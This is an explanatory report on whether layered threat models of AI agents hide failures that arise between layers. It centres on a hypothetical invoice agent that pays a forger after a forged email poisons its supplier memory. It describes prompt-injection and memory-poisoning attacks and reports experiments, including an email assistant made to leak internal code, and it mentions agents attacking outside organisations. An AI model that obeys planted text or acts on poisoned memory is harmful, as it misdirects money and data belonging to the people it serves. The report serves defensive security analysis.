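# Whether layered models of AI systems hide failures that arise between layers

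## What is a layered view of an AI system, and what is a cross-layer failure?

A layered model describes an AI system as a stack of levels, each with its own parts, threats and controls. A typical stack runs from the AI model at the bottom, through data, software framework and computing infrastructure, to the ecosystem of users and outside services at the top. Engineers use layered models to divide up work, and security analysts use them to look for risks one level at a time. A cross-layer failure is a harm that can only be explained with facts about at least two levels. People who examine each level separately may miss such failures. This concern is greatest for agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions over several steps.

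### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. For example, an agent that files travel receipts might find that the expense system rejects a hotel bill, ask to fetch the company's expense policy, read it and change its plan.

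The central component is a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what should come next. By itself it can only produce text. Tools let it act. When the model writes a request in the right form, ordinary software carries it out, for example by sending an email or searching a database, and returns the result as text. Memory keeps information available for later use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes four kinds: the current conversation, a temporary store for one session, a long-term store that outlasts the session, and learned patterns of tool use.

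Permissions determine which actions the agent may take. Some Anthropic products let users set each action to always allowed, allowed after approval, or blocked. Hosting is the computer and account on which the agent runs, and it determines what the agent can reach. The same agent can access different data from a laptop inside a company network than from a personal phone.

All of these meet in the context window, the single stream of text that the model reads each time it decides what to do. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the window holds standing instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and the message history. Notes in long-term memory stay outside the window until the agent retrieves them. When the window fills up, some agents summarise the history and continue from the summary. The summary can leave out details that matter later, possibly including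 who wrote a given sentence.

The mixing matters because a model cannot reliably tell instructions from information. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model treats both as text to continue. The model may therefore follow text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction, which is called prompt injection. For example, a job applicant can hide a sentence in a CV that tells the reader to approve the CV, and a recruiter's AI system may obey. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to resist them or by marking outside material as data, but David C doubts that anything will ever remove the problem completely.

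According to Chu, agents make the problem worse because tool results usually re-enter the context with no indication of how much to trust them. Instructions should take priority in a fixed order: the developer's, then those of the business running the agent, then the user's, and last anything from the surrounding environment. In practice, most agents trust the environment far more than this order allows, so a stranger's email can carry about as much weight as the business's own rules.

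### What a layer is for

Network engineers have long used the seven-layer OSI model, which lets specialists in cabling and web traffic work without learning each other's trade. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) gives a similar reason for MAESTRO, its seven-layer model of AI agents, in which each layer hides its complexity from the layers above. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) expands the model to ten layers. Hiding detail is part of the purpose of layers, and the worry about cross-layer failures is that the hidden detail sometimes matters.

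Layers also help a designer decide where to put a control. Chu gives the example of two attacks that security taxonomies often group together as "adversarial inputs". One alters the numbers a model computes with, and the other plants a false document in an agent's memory. The shared label obscures the fact that the first calls for a defence in the model and the second for one in how the system manages its memory.

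Chu also offers a test for when two things belong to separate layers. An attack through one must go undetected at the other without extra monitoring, and the controls that work on one must not work on the other. This test places the boundary between layers where one layer's checks stop detecting attacks, so those checks, each run alone, would probably miss some of what crosses it.

The boundaries between layers are partly a matter of choice. Chu counts a model's trained weights and its live reasoning as two layers, although a single neural network does both jobs. Anthropic divides an agent into model, harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), tools and environment, and calls these four parts both "components" and "layers". *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) defines its layers by scale: the single agent, the group of agents, the team of people and agents,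 and the whole automated fleet. A failure can cross layers in one of these schemes and stay inside a single layer in another, so anyone making a claim about cross-layer failures has to state which layers they mean.

### The invoice agent

In a hypothetical example, a mid-sized British firm uses an invoice agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads suppliers' emails, looks up each supplier's bank details in its memory, and pays the bill through the firm's bank. When a supplier writes to say that it has changed banks, the agent updates its memory. The agent can pay any account number, and only payments above £20,000 need an accounts clerk's approval.

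| Layer | Parts of the invoice agent | What a check of this layer alone would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model, which the firm rents from an outside provider | Does it read invoices correctly and follow instructions? |
| Data | The supplier memory, with names, bank details and notes; the archive of past invoices | Are the records complete, private and in the right format? |
| Framework | The program that runs the loop; the standing instructions; the mailbox tool; the memory tool; the payment tool | Does each tool do what its description promises? |
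| Infrastructure | The cloud server; the payment credential, which lets the agent draw on the firm's account; the activity log | Can an intruder get in? Do staff keep the credential secret? |
| Ecosystem | The suppliers; the bank; the accounts clerk | Does the firm know whom it is dealing with? |

A component is a single part, such as the payment tool, and a layer usually holds several. Components in the same layer can also interact badly. Suppose the mailbox tool extracts the amount from each invoice but drops the currency, and the payment tool treats every amount as pounds. A Japanese supplier's bill for 15,000 yen, worth less than £100, then becomes a payment of £15,000, small enough to go out without the clerk's approval. The interaction of two components in one layer, the framework, explains the loss, so it is not a cross-layer failure. A reviewer who tested each tool separately could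 still miss it.

The problem of checking parts one at a time is therefore not limited to layered models. Layering also divides the work among different groups. The provider tests the model, the IT department secures the server, and the finance department vets the suppliers. The people responsible for different layers often do not share what they find, which leaves gaps between the layers.

### Propagation, conjunction and mismatch

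A failure is cross-layer if explaining it requires more than one layer. Involvement alone is not enough, because almost any harm involves every layer, if only because the server must be running. If the model misreads a 1 as a 7 on a bill and the firm overpays by £600, the payment tool took part, but the misreading explains the loss, so the failure belongs to the model layer. Someone could object that the payment tool should have compared the bill with earlier ones. Such judgements are hard to avoid, so two careful people may classify the same incident differently.

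In propagation, a fault in one layer causes damage in another. For example, an intruder breaks into the invoice agent's cloud server and changes an account number in the supplier memory, so the next payment goes to the intruder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts in one layer and spreads to others. A good enough check of the layer where the failure starts could in principle find the original fault.

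Conditions that each pass their own layer's check can cause harm in conjunction. For example, an agent's supplier memory accepts new bank details from an email, and its payment credential covers any account. The rules of each layer allow this, but the combination lets one forged email redirect a payment. Neither condition looks like a defect to the person who checks that layer, because suppliers do change banks and an agent that pays bills needs a way to pay them.

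David C passes on a rule of thumb that would catch the problem: when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The firm would not let a stranger use its payment tool, so a model reading a stranger's email should not have the tool either. Applying the rule requires knowing both whose text is in the context window and what the agent can do, which are in different rows of the table. Authority can be spread out in the same way. Darapaneni and colleagues describe it as the combination of what an agent may read, infer, call and do, so no single permission shows how much power the agent has.

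Whether a failure counts as conjunction or propagation depends on how strict the checks are. If the firm's rules for the data layer required a phone call to the supplier before any change of bank details, the forged entry would count as a fault in that layer, and the theft would be propagation. This supports the use of layers, because tightening one layer's rules can turn a conjunction into something that layer's own reviewers can see. But someone has to know that the rule needs tightening, and the reason lies in another layer. The stricter rule would also slow down every honest supplier who changes banks.

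In mismatch, one layer relies on a false assumption about another. The bank treats every payment request as one that a person has approved, while the agent's loop sends requests of up to £20,000 with no person involved. The idea comes from software engineering. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009), in *Architectural Mismatch*, look back on their attempt in the 1990s to build a system from reusable parts. They were reasonably skilled, had the source code, and used each part for its advertised purpose, yet the result was slow, bulky and brittle. Almost all their problems arose because the parts were built on incompatible assumptions about their surroundings.

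Garlan and colleagues sort those assumptions by whether they concern the infrastructure beneath a part, the applications that use it, or its peers at the same level. Assumptions about infrastructure or applications can cause a cross-layer mismatch, while assumptions about peers cause failures like the one with the yen, which stay inside one layer.

Some evidence suggests that propagation and mismatch are common enough to matter in production. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) classifies 150 incidents from systems with two or more interacting AI components. About 7% were timeout cascades, in which a slow response from one service holds up whatever depends on it, and about 5% were errors in converting data passed between components. The boundaries in the study are between components, so some of these incidents may fall within a single layer. Because the study left out systems with only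 one AI component, the percentages don't measure how common such failures are among AI failures in general.

### Three ways to hide a failure

The claim that layered models hide cross-layer failures can mean at least three different things, and the evidence for each is different.

A layered model may be unable to represent a cross-layer failure. If the firm's risk register has one heading per layer and every entry must go under a single heading, the entry "the memory accepts new details from emails and the credential covers any account" fits under none of them. An analyst can split the entry in two, but then each half looks harmless. This defect is easy to spot by reading the model and easy to repair by adding a heading for combinations.

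A model may have that heading but give no procedure for filling it in. The five layers of the invoice agent allow 26 combinations of two or more layers. The table lists 14 parts, which make 74 pairs and 352 groups of three that cross a layer boundary. Somebody could work through the pairs in a day or two, but the groups of three would take longer, and a real agent has many more parts. Without a way to decide which combinations to examine, the analyst relies on experience and imagination. Testing whether a model hides failures in this sense therefore requires seeing what people find when they use it.

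Investigators who use a layered model may also wrongly blame a single layer after a failure, because people tend to find the kinds of cause they expect accidents to have. After the forged email, the firm might notice that the money left through the payment tool, lower the tool's limit to £5,000 and close the case, even though the memory still accepts new bank details from anyone who writes in. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the layer where harm appears is usually not the layer where the control belongs. That describes the firm's mistake, but "usually" is not a measured frequency, because they chose their cases for having failures that spread.

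Even careful classification can focus attention on a single layer. Chu assigns two real incidents, a data leak through an email tool and a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, to one layer each, and derives a different control from each assignment. This gives a designer a clear place to start, but the label alone doesn't show what the other layers contributed.

The answer may well differ between the three senses. A model with a heading for combinations can represent the forged-email theft without giving the analyst a good way to find it beforehand. It might still help after the theft, if investigators use its layers as a checklist and ask what each one contributed before settling on a cause.

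## What do the published layered models say about interactions?

The published layered models name failures that cross layers, so an analyst can record them, but the models differ in how much they help the analyst find them. Huang's MAESTRO lists threats within each layer in detail but gives only a short, general instruction to look for interactions. A later playbook adds a much fuller procedure, but only worked examples support it, so it is uncertain how well the procedure would work on an unfamiliar system.

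### How the models divide a system

Huang designed MAESTRO for threat modelling, in which analysts list the ways someone could attack a system before anyone does. Huang thought older methods, such as Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts threats into six types, dealt poorly with agents that learn, act unpredictably and interact with each other. The Cloud Security Alliance has since officially adopted MAESTRO, and Huang considers it highly relevant to the July 2026 incidents in which AI agents under evaluation attacked outside organisations.

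An open-source playbook, MAESTRO (2026), keeps Huang's seven layers and adds a separate "Cross-Layer" category. It also draws on the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security.

Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model, published in April 2026, also has seven layers, but most are parts of the agent itself. The ecosystem layer covers what an operator installs, such as tool servers and model files. The governance layer covers the logs and rules that let people hold someone responsible for what an agent did.

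*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) deals mainly with breakdowns rather than attacks. Its eleven-layer "failure stack" therefore starts with processors and electricity, which Chu leaves out.

| Layer | Huang | Chu | Lin and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foundation models | Foundation (the trained model) | Hardware |
| 2 | Data operations | Cognitive (reasoning during a task) | Power and energy |
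| 3 | Agent frameworks | Memory | System software |
| 4 | Deployment and infrastructure | Tool execution | AI frameworks |
| 5 | Evaluation and observability | Multi-agent coordination | Models |
| 6 | Security and compliance | Ecosystem | Data |
| 7 | Agent ecosystem | Governance | Applications |
| 8–11 | | | Execution; monitoring; learning; AI agent |

### The same failure under different boundaries

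The forged email that changes a supplier's bank details exploits both the invoice agent's memory and its authority to pay. The MAESTRO playbook places memory poisoning mainly in the data operations layer, and privilege abuse in the infrastructure and security layers. Chu puts memory and tools in separate layers. Lin and Zhang put the integrity of an agent's memory under data and the agent's permissions under applications. The theft therefore crosses layers in all three models. However, Chu reports that a rival survey by Tang and colleagues groups memory and tools together as "internal" attacks, so the theft would stay within one category there.

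Chu and the MAESTRO playbook classify a slightly altered version of the theft differently. In this version, the forged email asks for immediate payment to a new account, and the agent obeys without storing anything. Chu assigns both prompt injection from outside content and privilege escalation to tool execution, so the theft belongs to one layer. The playbook's checklist lists prompt injection under the foundation model and over-privileged access under infrastructure, so the same theft crosses layers.

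In general, the more layers a model divides a system into, the more failures count as cross-layer, starting from none in a model with one layer. If every component had its own layer, every harmful interaction between components would count, even the invoice agent's confusion of yen with pounds.

Chu separates layers by what each layer's checks can detect, so the boundaries follow kinds of data. For example, a filter that checks the format of a tool's reply cannot spot a manipulated entry among the lists of numbers that a memory system uses to search its contents. But a firm's staff may divide their work differently. An engineer who reviews both the supplier memory and the payment tool can notice the dangerous combination, even though it crosses one of Chu's boundaries. If two people review different parts of the tool layer, they can miss a combination within that layer.

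### Which interactions the models name

Huang lists 50 threats within layers: 13 in the agent ecosystem, 7 in security and compliance, and 6 in each of the other five. The list of cross-layer threats has 5 entries:

- **Supply chain attacks:** someone tampers with a component in one layer, such as a software library, to affect others.
- **Lateral movement:** an intruder uses access to one layer to break into another.
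- **Privilege escalation:** an agent or attacker gains unauthorised powers in one layer and uses them elsewhere.
- **Data leakage:** one layer exposes another's sensitive data.
- **Goal misalignment cascades:** an agent with corrupted goals spreads the problem to other agents.

The ratio of ten to one somewhat overstates the imbalance. Supply chain attacks and lateral movement appear in both lists, and Huang's description of lateral movement in the infrastructure layer already includes the attacker reaching other systems and data.

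The kind of interaction matters more than the number. Apart from data leakage, every entry on the cross-layer list is a case of propagation rather than conjunction, because it starts with something that has already gone wrong in one place. Huang's worked example is also a case of propagation. An attacker breaks into the software container that runs an agent and plants malicious data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the next update of the model.

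Huang's 55 entries also leave out half of what makes the forged-email theft possible, because none describes an agent that simply holds more authority than its task requires. That problem would fit in the security and compliance layer, but all seven threats listed there concern AI agents that do security work, such as bias in an agent that looks for intruders. Huang does list the misuse of an agent's tools, which is what the thief achieves, but not the excess authority that allows it.

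Lin and Zhang also concentrate on propagation, which they sort by direction:

- **Bottom-up cascades** start low in the stack. A badly calibrated vibration sensor on a train leads a model to predict defects that do not exist, and the operator reschedules trains for no reason.
- **Top-down cascades** start with an agent's decisions. Agents that bid in an electricity market can overload control software and destabilise the grid.
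- **Feedback loops** reinforce themselves. A medical model retrained on its own output introduces bias into the data, which makes the next version of the model worse.

The electricity example is close to a conjunction, because Lin and Zhang describe each bidding agent as acting rationally on its own. The harm comes from many reasonable bids that together exceed what the grid can absorb. Calling this a cascade may lead an investigator to look for a faulty agent when there is none.

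Lin and Zhang also tried to measure how aware practitioners are of such risks. They showed conference audiences 47 reliability topics and asked which they had considered in their work. At two conferences in 2025, most participants recognised fewer than 20. Lin and Zhang conclude that people notice failures of models and applications but rarely think about cascades.

The total score is a poor measure of cross-layer knowledge, because only 4 of the 47 topics cut across layers. Someone could recognise the other 43, miss all four and still reach the top level, "Comprehensive Cross-Layer Reliability", which starts at 40 points.

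Chu describes three attack chains that cross layers. In the first, hostile text enters the agent's memory through a tool and causes harm in a later session, when no one can tell from the logs who was responsible. In the second, an operator installs a model with a hidden trigger in its weights, which later distorts the model's reasoning. In the third, a compromised agent sends messages that override the safety training of other agents, which then pass the messages on. Each chain starts with an attacker, so these are also cases of propagation, although the first may come close to a conjunction if the memory's rules allow the harmful entry.

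Chu defines something very like a conjunction, called "semantic privilege escalation", in which an agent makes a series of tool calls that are each authorised but whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to authorise. Access controls that judge one call at a time cannot detect this. But Chu places the problem entirely within tool execution, so the model's clearest account of permitted parts combining to cause harm is about components inside one layer.

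MAESTRO's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* covers the widest range, with seven patterns, at least two of which can be conjunctions. In one, a user with limited rights asks an agent to do something, the agent acts through its own more powerful account, and an outside system trusts that account. Even if every login is valid, the user gets something done that they have no right to do. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. In the other, an agent produces more decisions than its human reviewers can read properly, and they begin to approve them out of habit.

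MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* adds examples of mismatch. The operator of a tool server can change a tool's description after a customer has approved it, while the customer's agent still relies on the approval. A user's permissions can also change after the agent checks them but before it acts.

Both examples come from a list of 12 "blindspot" threats that the playbook's main catalogue does not cover adequately. Eleven of the 12 affect two or more layers, but 14 of the playbook's 15 core threats are also marked in at least two columns of its matrix of threats and layers, if the cross-layer column counts. Affecting several layers therefore doesn't explain why the catalogue missed some threats. A threat that affects two layers may also be explainable from one of them alone.

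### From naming an interaction to finding one

MAESTRO has six steps. Analysts divide the system into seven layers, identify threats within each layer, identify threats that cross layers, assess each threat's likelihood and severity, plan countermeasures, and then implement them and monitor the system.

The second step is fairly easy to follow because Huang provides a list for each layer, which the analyst adapts to the system. In the third step, the analyst is to "analyze interactions between layers" and consider how a vulnerability in one could affect others. Seven layers have 21 pairs and 120 combinations of two or more, and Huang doesn't say what order to examine them in or when to stop. The instruction also focuses on vulnerabilities, so an analyst who finds none in the memory or the payment credential has nothing to trace into the next layer.

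People who apply MAESTRO have kept this emphasis. Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling OpenAI's Responses API with the MAESTRO Framework*, which analyses a service for building agents, presents the cross-layer question as how attackers could use vulnerabilities in one layer to compromise another. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a code scanner called TITO, which traces where in the stack a behaviour originates and how it spreads. A team can use it to repeat the third step on every version of its software. The scanner is probably well suited to tracing propagation, but it is less clear how it would handle two settings that are acceptable separately but dangerous together.

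Huang also lists threats for eight common agent designs. The invoice agent best fits the "task-oriented" design, an agent that does a specific job by calling other systems. For this design, Huang lists the threat of an attacker flooding the agent with requests, and suggests limiting the rate of requests and spreading the load. These are only examples, but this one would not lead an analyst to consider the forged email.

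Three of the MAESTRO playbook's ten phases deal directly with interactions. In the fourth phase, analysts group components into zones by level of trust, find every point where data or control passes between zones, and check the safeguards there. They also record where the system trusts something without verifying it, which is a good way to look for mismatches. In the fifth, they follow valuable items such as credentials and the agent's memory from creation to deletion. In the sixth, they analyse each layer and then look for interactions, partly by working through the seven patterns and partly by tracing paths from less trusted zones to more trusted ones.

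This procedure would probably expose the forged-email theft. The email comes from an untrusted outsider, passes through the mailbox tool and the model into the supplier memory, and later determines where the payment tool sends the firm's money. An analyst who traced that path would have good reason to ask why a stranger can choose a payment's destination, even without first knowing of a vulnerability. But the tracing follows data and trust, so it would work just as well on a diagram with no layers. The layers mainly help ensure that the diagram is complete.

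Other parts of the playbook are less suited to analyzing combinations of threats. The MAESTRO matrix has a row for each of the 15 core threats, a column for each layer, and a cross-layer column. Analysts read along a row to consider one threat at every layer, and down a column to consider every threat at one layer. Neither method considers threats in pairs, of which there are 105. For example, memory poisoning and privilege abuse are in separate rows, and none of the seven patterns explicitly combines them.

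The order of work may matter too. MAESTRO's *Checklists* has analysts complete the list for every layer before they start on the cross-layer one. This makes sense for propagation, because it helps to know the weak points before tracing where they lead. The earlier lists may contribute nothing to finding a conjunction, however, and a team short of time will probably cut the cross-layer list because it comes last.

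The playbook's main evidence for cross-layer analysis is the story of an agent that handles expense claims. The company requires receipts for anything over $25. The agent's language model invents a rule that claims under $1,000 need no receipt, and the agent stores the rule in the memory it searches for company policy. When an employee claims $950 without a receipt, the agent finds the invented rule and pays. According to MAESTRO, no single-layer analysis would have found the whole chain. A reviewer of the model would note that models sometimes invent things, a reviewer of the data would guard against outsiders, and a reviewer of the framework would see the payment tool working as designed.

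These reviews are hypothetical, and the data reviewer in them is not very thorough. The MAESTRO playbook's questions for the data layer include what feeds the store that the agent searches. A reviewer who pursued that question could discover that the model's own statements are stored alongside company documents, and could then require each entry to be labeled with its source. That remedy belongs to the data layer, and the reviewer could prevent the $950 claim this way without foreseeing it.

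The example therefore shows how a harm can pass through several layers, but it doesn't show that people who check each layer separately must miss it. A better test would give analysts an unfamiliar agent with a hidden flaw and compare those who use the full procedure with those who use only the lists for each layer.

Chu's model states what each layer assumes. The memory layer assumes that what it retrieves is reliable, the tool layer that tools report facts, the coordination layer that other agents can be trusted according to their role, and the governance layer that logs faithfully reflect what the agent intended. A reviewer can turn each assumption into a question for whoever is responsible for the other layers. For the invoice agent, the first question would be whether anything makes the supplier memory reliable. Nothing does, because anyone with an email address can change it.

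Chu also lists, for each of seven known classes of attack, the defences to use together, usually from more than one layer, and the risks that remain. These lists help a designer who already knows which attack to expect, but are less useful for discovering a combination that nobody has described.

### What researchers have studied

Chu's survey gives a rough idea of how much researchers have studied interactions. It covers 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 and sorts them into a grid of seven layers by four time classes. An attack's time class depends on whether it does harm within one run of the model, later in the same session, in a later session, or on no fixed schedule, as with gradual drift or a hidden trigger.

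A paper can occupy several cells of the grid. The 116 papers have 144 assignments in total, only 28 more than one each, so at least 88 papers occupy a single cell. Most of this research therefore concentrates on one layer at a time. But Chu assigned papers by their main contribution, so some may discuss other layers in passing.

Chu instead emphasises that only 9 of the 144 assignments (6.3%) are in both the top three layers and the two slowest time classes, where Chu believes the most severe threats are. The top three layers have 38 assignments in all and the two slow classes have 39, so about 10 would fall in both if layer and time were unrelated. Researchers have neglected the upper layers and the slow attacks, but have not especially neglected the combination.

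The claim about severity is weaker, because only one of Chu's three examples, agents whose goals have gone wrong, clearly belongs in the neglected area. The other two are secret collusion between agents and corruption of long-term memory. Elsewhere in the survey, Chu assigns collusion to the two faster time classes and memory poisoning to the memory layer, which is not one of the top three layers.

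Chu was also the only person to classify the papers, and warns that any cell could be off by one. When a paper was ambiguous, Chu chose the lower layer and the faster class, which tends to reduce the count in the area that turned out to be small. In Chu's robustness check, the share stayed below 9% under other assumptions. The search mostly left out conference talks by hackers, companies' security notices and reports from teams hired to attack systems, which may well be where people describe attacks on whole products.

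The finding about benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems, depends less on such judgements. None of the ten agent benchmarks in the survey tests attacks in the two slow classes. Five of them cover more than one of Chu's layers, so the gap in time is more consistent than the gap in layers. A test that ends with the session cannot show whether a false account number stored during it will redirect a payment days later.

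## How do a poisoned memory and excess privilege combine?

A poisoned memory gives an agent false information, and excess privilege lets the agent do damage with it. Experiments since 2025 show that outsiders can often get hostile content into an agent's memory and that agents often act on it later. But these experiments leave the agent's permissions fixed, so they don't measure how much of the harm depends on the combination.

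### Three ordinary steps

Suppose on 3 March a forger posing as one of the firm's timber suppliers emails the invoice agent to say the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the supplier memory, as its standing instructions require. The email contains a false statement but no hidden command, so a filter that looks for prompt injection would probably let it through.

Someone reviewing the model layer would see that the model read the email correctly and followed its instructions. In the framework layer, the memory tool put the new number in the right field. In the data layer, the entry is complete, has the right number of digits, belongs to a real supplier and looks like the legitimate changes that suppliers make every year. To discover that the number is false, a reviewer would have to phone the supplier, which the firm's rules don't require.

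On 27 March the real supplier sends a real invoice for £8,400. The agent starts a new session, a separate run with a fresh context window that doesn't contain the forged email, and looks up the supplier's bank details. The data reviewer would see a correct lookup that returned the latest entry for the right supplier. The bank details now come from the firm's own records, so they look more trustworthy than they did when they arrived by email.

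This also weakens David C's rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The firm could follow the rule by giving the payment tool to a second agent that reads the supplier memory and a list of amounts due but no emails. That agent would still pay the forger, unless each memory entry recorded who supplied it.

The agent then pays. The infrastructure reviewer would see a valid credential, used by the program the firm issued it to. The framework reviewer would see a payment that matches the invoice and falls below the £20,000 limit. The firm did intend the agent to pay this supplier £8,400. The agent's authority is excessive only in that it can pay an account nobody at the firm has confirmed. A reviewer can easily miss this, because permission to pay suppliers and permission to pay any account have the same effect as long as the memory is correct.

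The theft is one of the attacks that do harm in a later session, which Chu calls "cross-session cumulative", or T3. Planting the poisoned memory looks like a normal write, using it later looks like a normal read, and no single session holds evidence of both. A monitor that examines one session at a time would record a change of bank details on 3 March and a routine payment on 27 March.

Chu expects audits that follow memory across sessions to detect these attacks. An audit of the invoice agent could trace the payment back to the email, but every payment to a supplier that really had changed banks would leave the same trail. Someone would still have to check the account numbers with the suppliers. Audits probably work better when the planted content is an instruction, which an honest supplier has little reason to send.

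*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates permission to store information from the authority to influence an action. The firm can reasonably let its agent record a supplier's claim to have changed banks. The danger arises when the agent pays the new account because of that claim, without anyone making a further decision. Chen and colleagues argue that classifying such an incident as a memory, prompt injection or tool use failure can split one causal chain and obscure where it became unsafe. In the firm's case, that happened when the agent treated the claim as a payment instruction, and none of the firm's reviewers is responsible for that step.

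### Hardy's compiler

The theft is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers gave a compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write to files in a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

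The compiler had some authority from the user and some from the company, but it could not specify which it was using for a given task. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it. It became wrong when they gave the compiler the extra permission, and they could have noticed this only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The loss resulted from the code and the permission together, in a system with no AI.

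Hardy also objected that the system used one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write to and another to decide whether the compiler was allowed to write to it. The invoice agent likewise uses the supplier memory to determine which account to pay, while the credential determines whether the payment goes through. The bank checks the credential, but nothing checks whether the person who chose the account had any right to the firm's money. Hardy's remedy was a "capability", which both identifies a file and grants permission to use it.

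The agent's error is harder to trace than the compiler's. The compiler received the file name and misused its permission in a single run, so a full record of that run would have contained both events. With enough patience, Tymshare's programmers could also have listed every place where the compiler wrote a file. A language model decides what to store and which tools to use as it runs, so an agent with many tools has no such list.

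### A loss that neither review contains

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the invoice agent makes 10,000 payments a year and 1 in 1,000 draws on a poisoned memory entry. If the agent has full authority to pay, it sends all 10 of those payments to the wrong account. If a clerk has to approve every payment and catches 90% of the wrong ones, only 1 goes to the wrong account.

| Misdirected payments per year (invented) | Full authority | Second approval |
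|---|---|---|
| Clean memory | 0 | 0 |
| 1 payment in 1,000 draws on a poisoned entry | 10 | 1 |

A very thorough data reviewer might discover the rate of 1 in 1,000, but that could mean ten losses or one, depending on an approval rule in another layer. The reviewer of the agent's payment authority might note that payments below £20,000 go through without anyone's approval. Depending on the state of the memory, this could result in ten losses or none. Each reviewer has only some of the numbers needed to calculate the expected number of losses, which is the number of payments multiplied by the share that draws on poisoned entries and by the share of wrong payments that get past approval.

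A memory that gives the right bank account for 99.9% of payments would pass many reviews of data quality. Out of 10,000 payments, ten would be wrong, and all ten could come from one false entry for a supplier that sends an invoice most months. If the memory holds 1,000 suppliers, a reviewer who checks 50 entries at random has only a 5% chance of including the false one.

The example assumes the clerk's success rate doesn't depend on the memory. But a clerk who compares each account number with the supplier memory would find that every number matches and catch none of the ten. The firm might have measured the 90% by adding typing errors to the payment queue, a test that would not reveal this weakness. The approval rule would then rest on a false assumption about the data layer, so the theft would involve a mismatch as well as a conjunction.

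### What the experiments measured

Experiments show how often an attempted attack gets through each step, but not how many entries in a real firm's memory are false, because the researchers plant the hostile content themselves.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack called MINJA on agents that answer medical queries, shop online and answer multiple-choice questions. The attacker was an ordinary user who could only send queries to the agent, and the agent's memory was shared among users. In one test, the attacker tried to make the agent retrieve the wrong patient's records when it was later asked about a particular patient.

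On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a malicious record succeeded, but this better-known figure measures only whether the record was written to memory. An average of 76.8% of later test questions produced the reasoning that the attacker wanted, ranging from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% for a shopping agent.

Harmless records in memory sometimes protected against the attack. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital dataset but stayed above 80% in two other settings. The invoice agent would probably get little protection, because a lookup by supplier name finds the false entry no matter how many other suppliers are in memory.

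*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks hidden in documents and measured separately how often planted memories were written, retrieved and used. Some of these memories were meant to change an agent's actions, such as how it handled files. When the model managed its own memory, the share of such memories it stored ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4.

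Once a memory was in place, the system retrieved it for 94–98% of related tasks, and the agents acted on 60–89% of the memories they retrieved. From start to finish, the attacks succeeded in 3–66% of related tasks and at most 5% of unrelated ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the hostile memories, but it still acted on 60% of those it retrieved for related tasks. A firm that relied on this low storage rate could lose much of the benefit if false entries arrived another way, such as an import from an old supplier database. The model seldom acted on the memories in unrelated tasks, so a tester who tried the agent on other work would usually see nothing wrong.

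Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025, includes a case study in which researchers changed a setting outside the memory of an AI system. They built an email assistant that could decide what to remember. They sent it one poisoned email, designed to make it forward messages about the company's internal code to an outsider, and then 30 ordinary emails, ten of which were about the code and called for a reply.

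The attack succeeded in 4 of the 10 cases. In the other 6, the assistant did not check its memory before replying. Microsoft then added an instruction to search the memory before answering any email, and the success rate rose to more than 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly.

With so few emails, the size of the increase is uncertain, but the mechanism is clear. A reviewer of the framework layer could easily recommend that an assistant check its records before replying, which would be good advice if the memory were clean. Here, that change made the poisoned memory more harmful without altering its contents. But the assistant had the same authority in both tests, so the case study doesn't show what would have happened if it had needed approval to email outsiders.

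The Microsoft attack planted an instruction, whereas a false account number is a plausible fact. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) treats such facts as a separate class of attack. They contain no suspicious wording for a filter to find, and the agent stores them because they look relevant. Across six classes of attack on two agents, the average success rate was 50.46%, and the average rate of later retrieval was 41.05%. The rates for plausible facts alone may be higher or lower.

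A strict memory format doesn't help much against this kind of attack, because a false account number fits the account-number field as well as a true one. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) does report, however, that attacks transferred less well to memories that allow only certain kinds of entry.

Dash and colleagues also trace memory poisoning to weaknesses in the model, its instructions and the system's architecture. They describe four routes by which content enters memory, three of which expose weaknesses in more than one of these. For example, a model may fail to track where a statement came from, vague instructions may tell it to save anything important, and the system may then store the result without checking it. The poisoning can therefore be a cross-layer failure regardless of what the agent is allowed to do.

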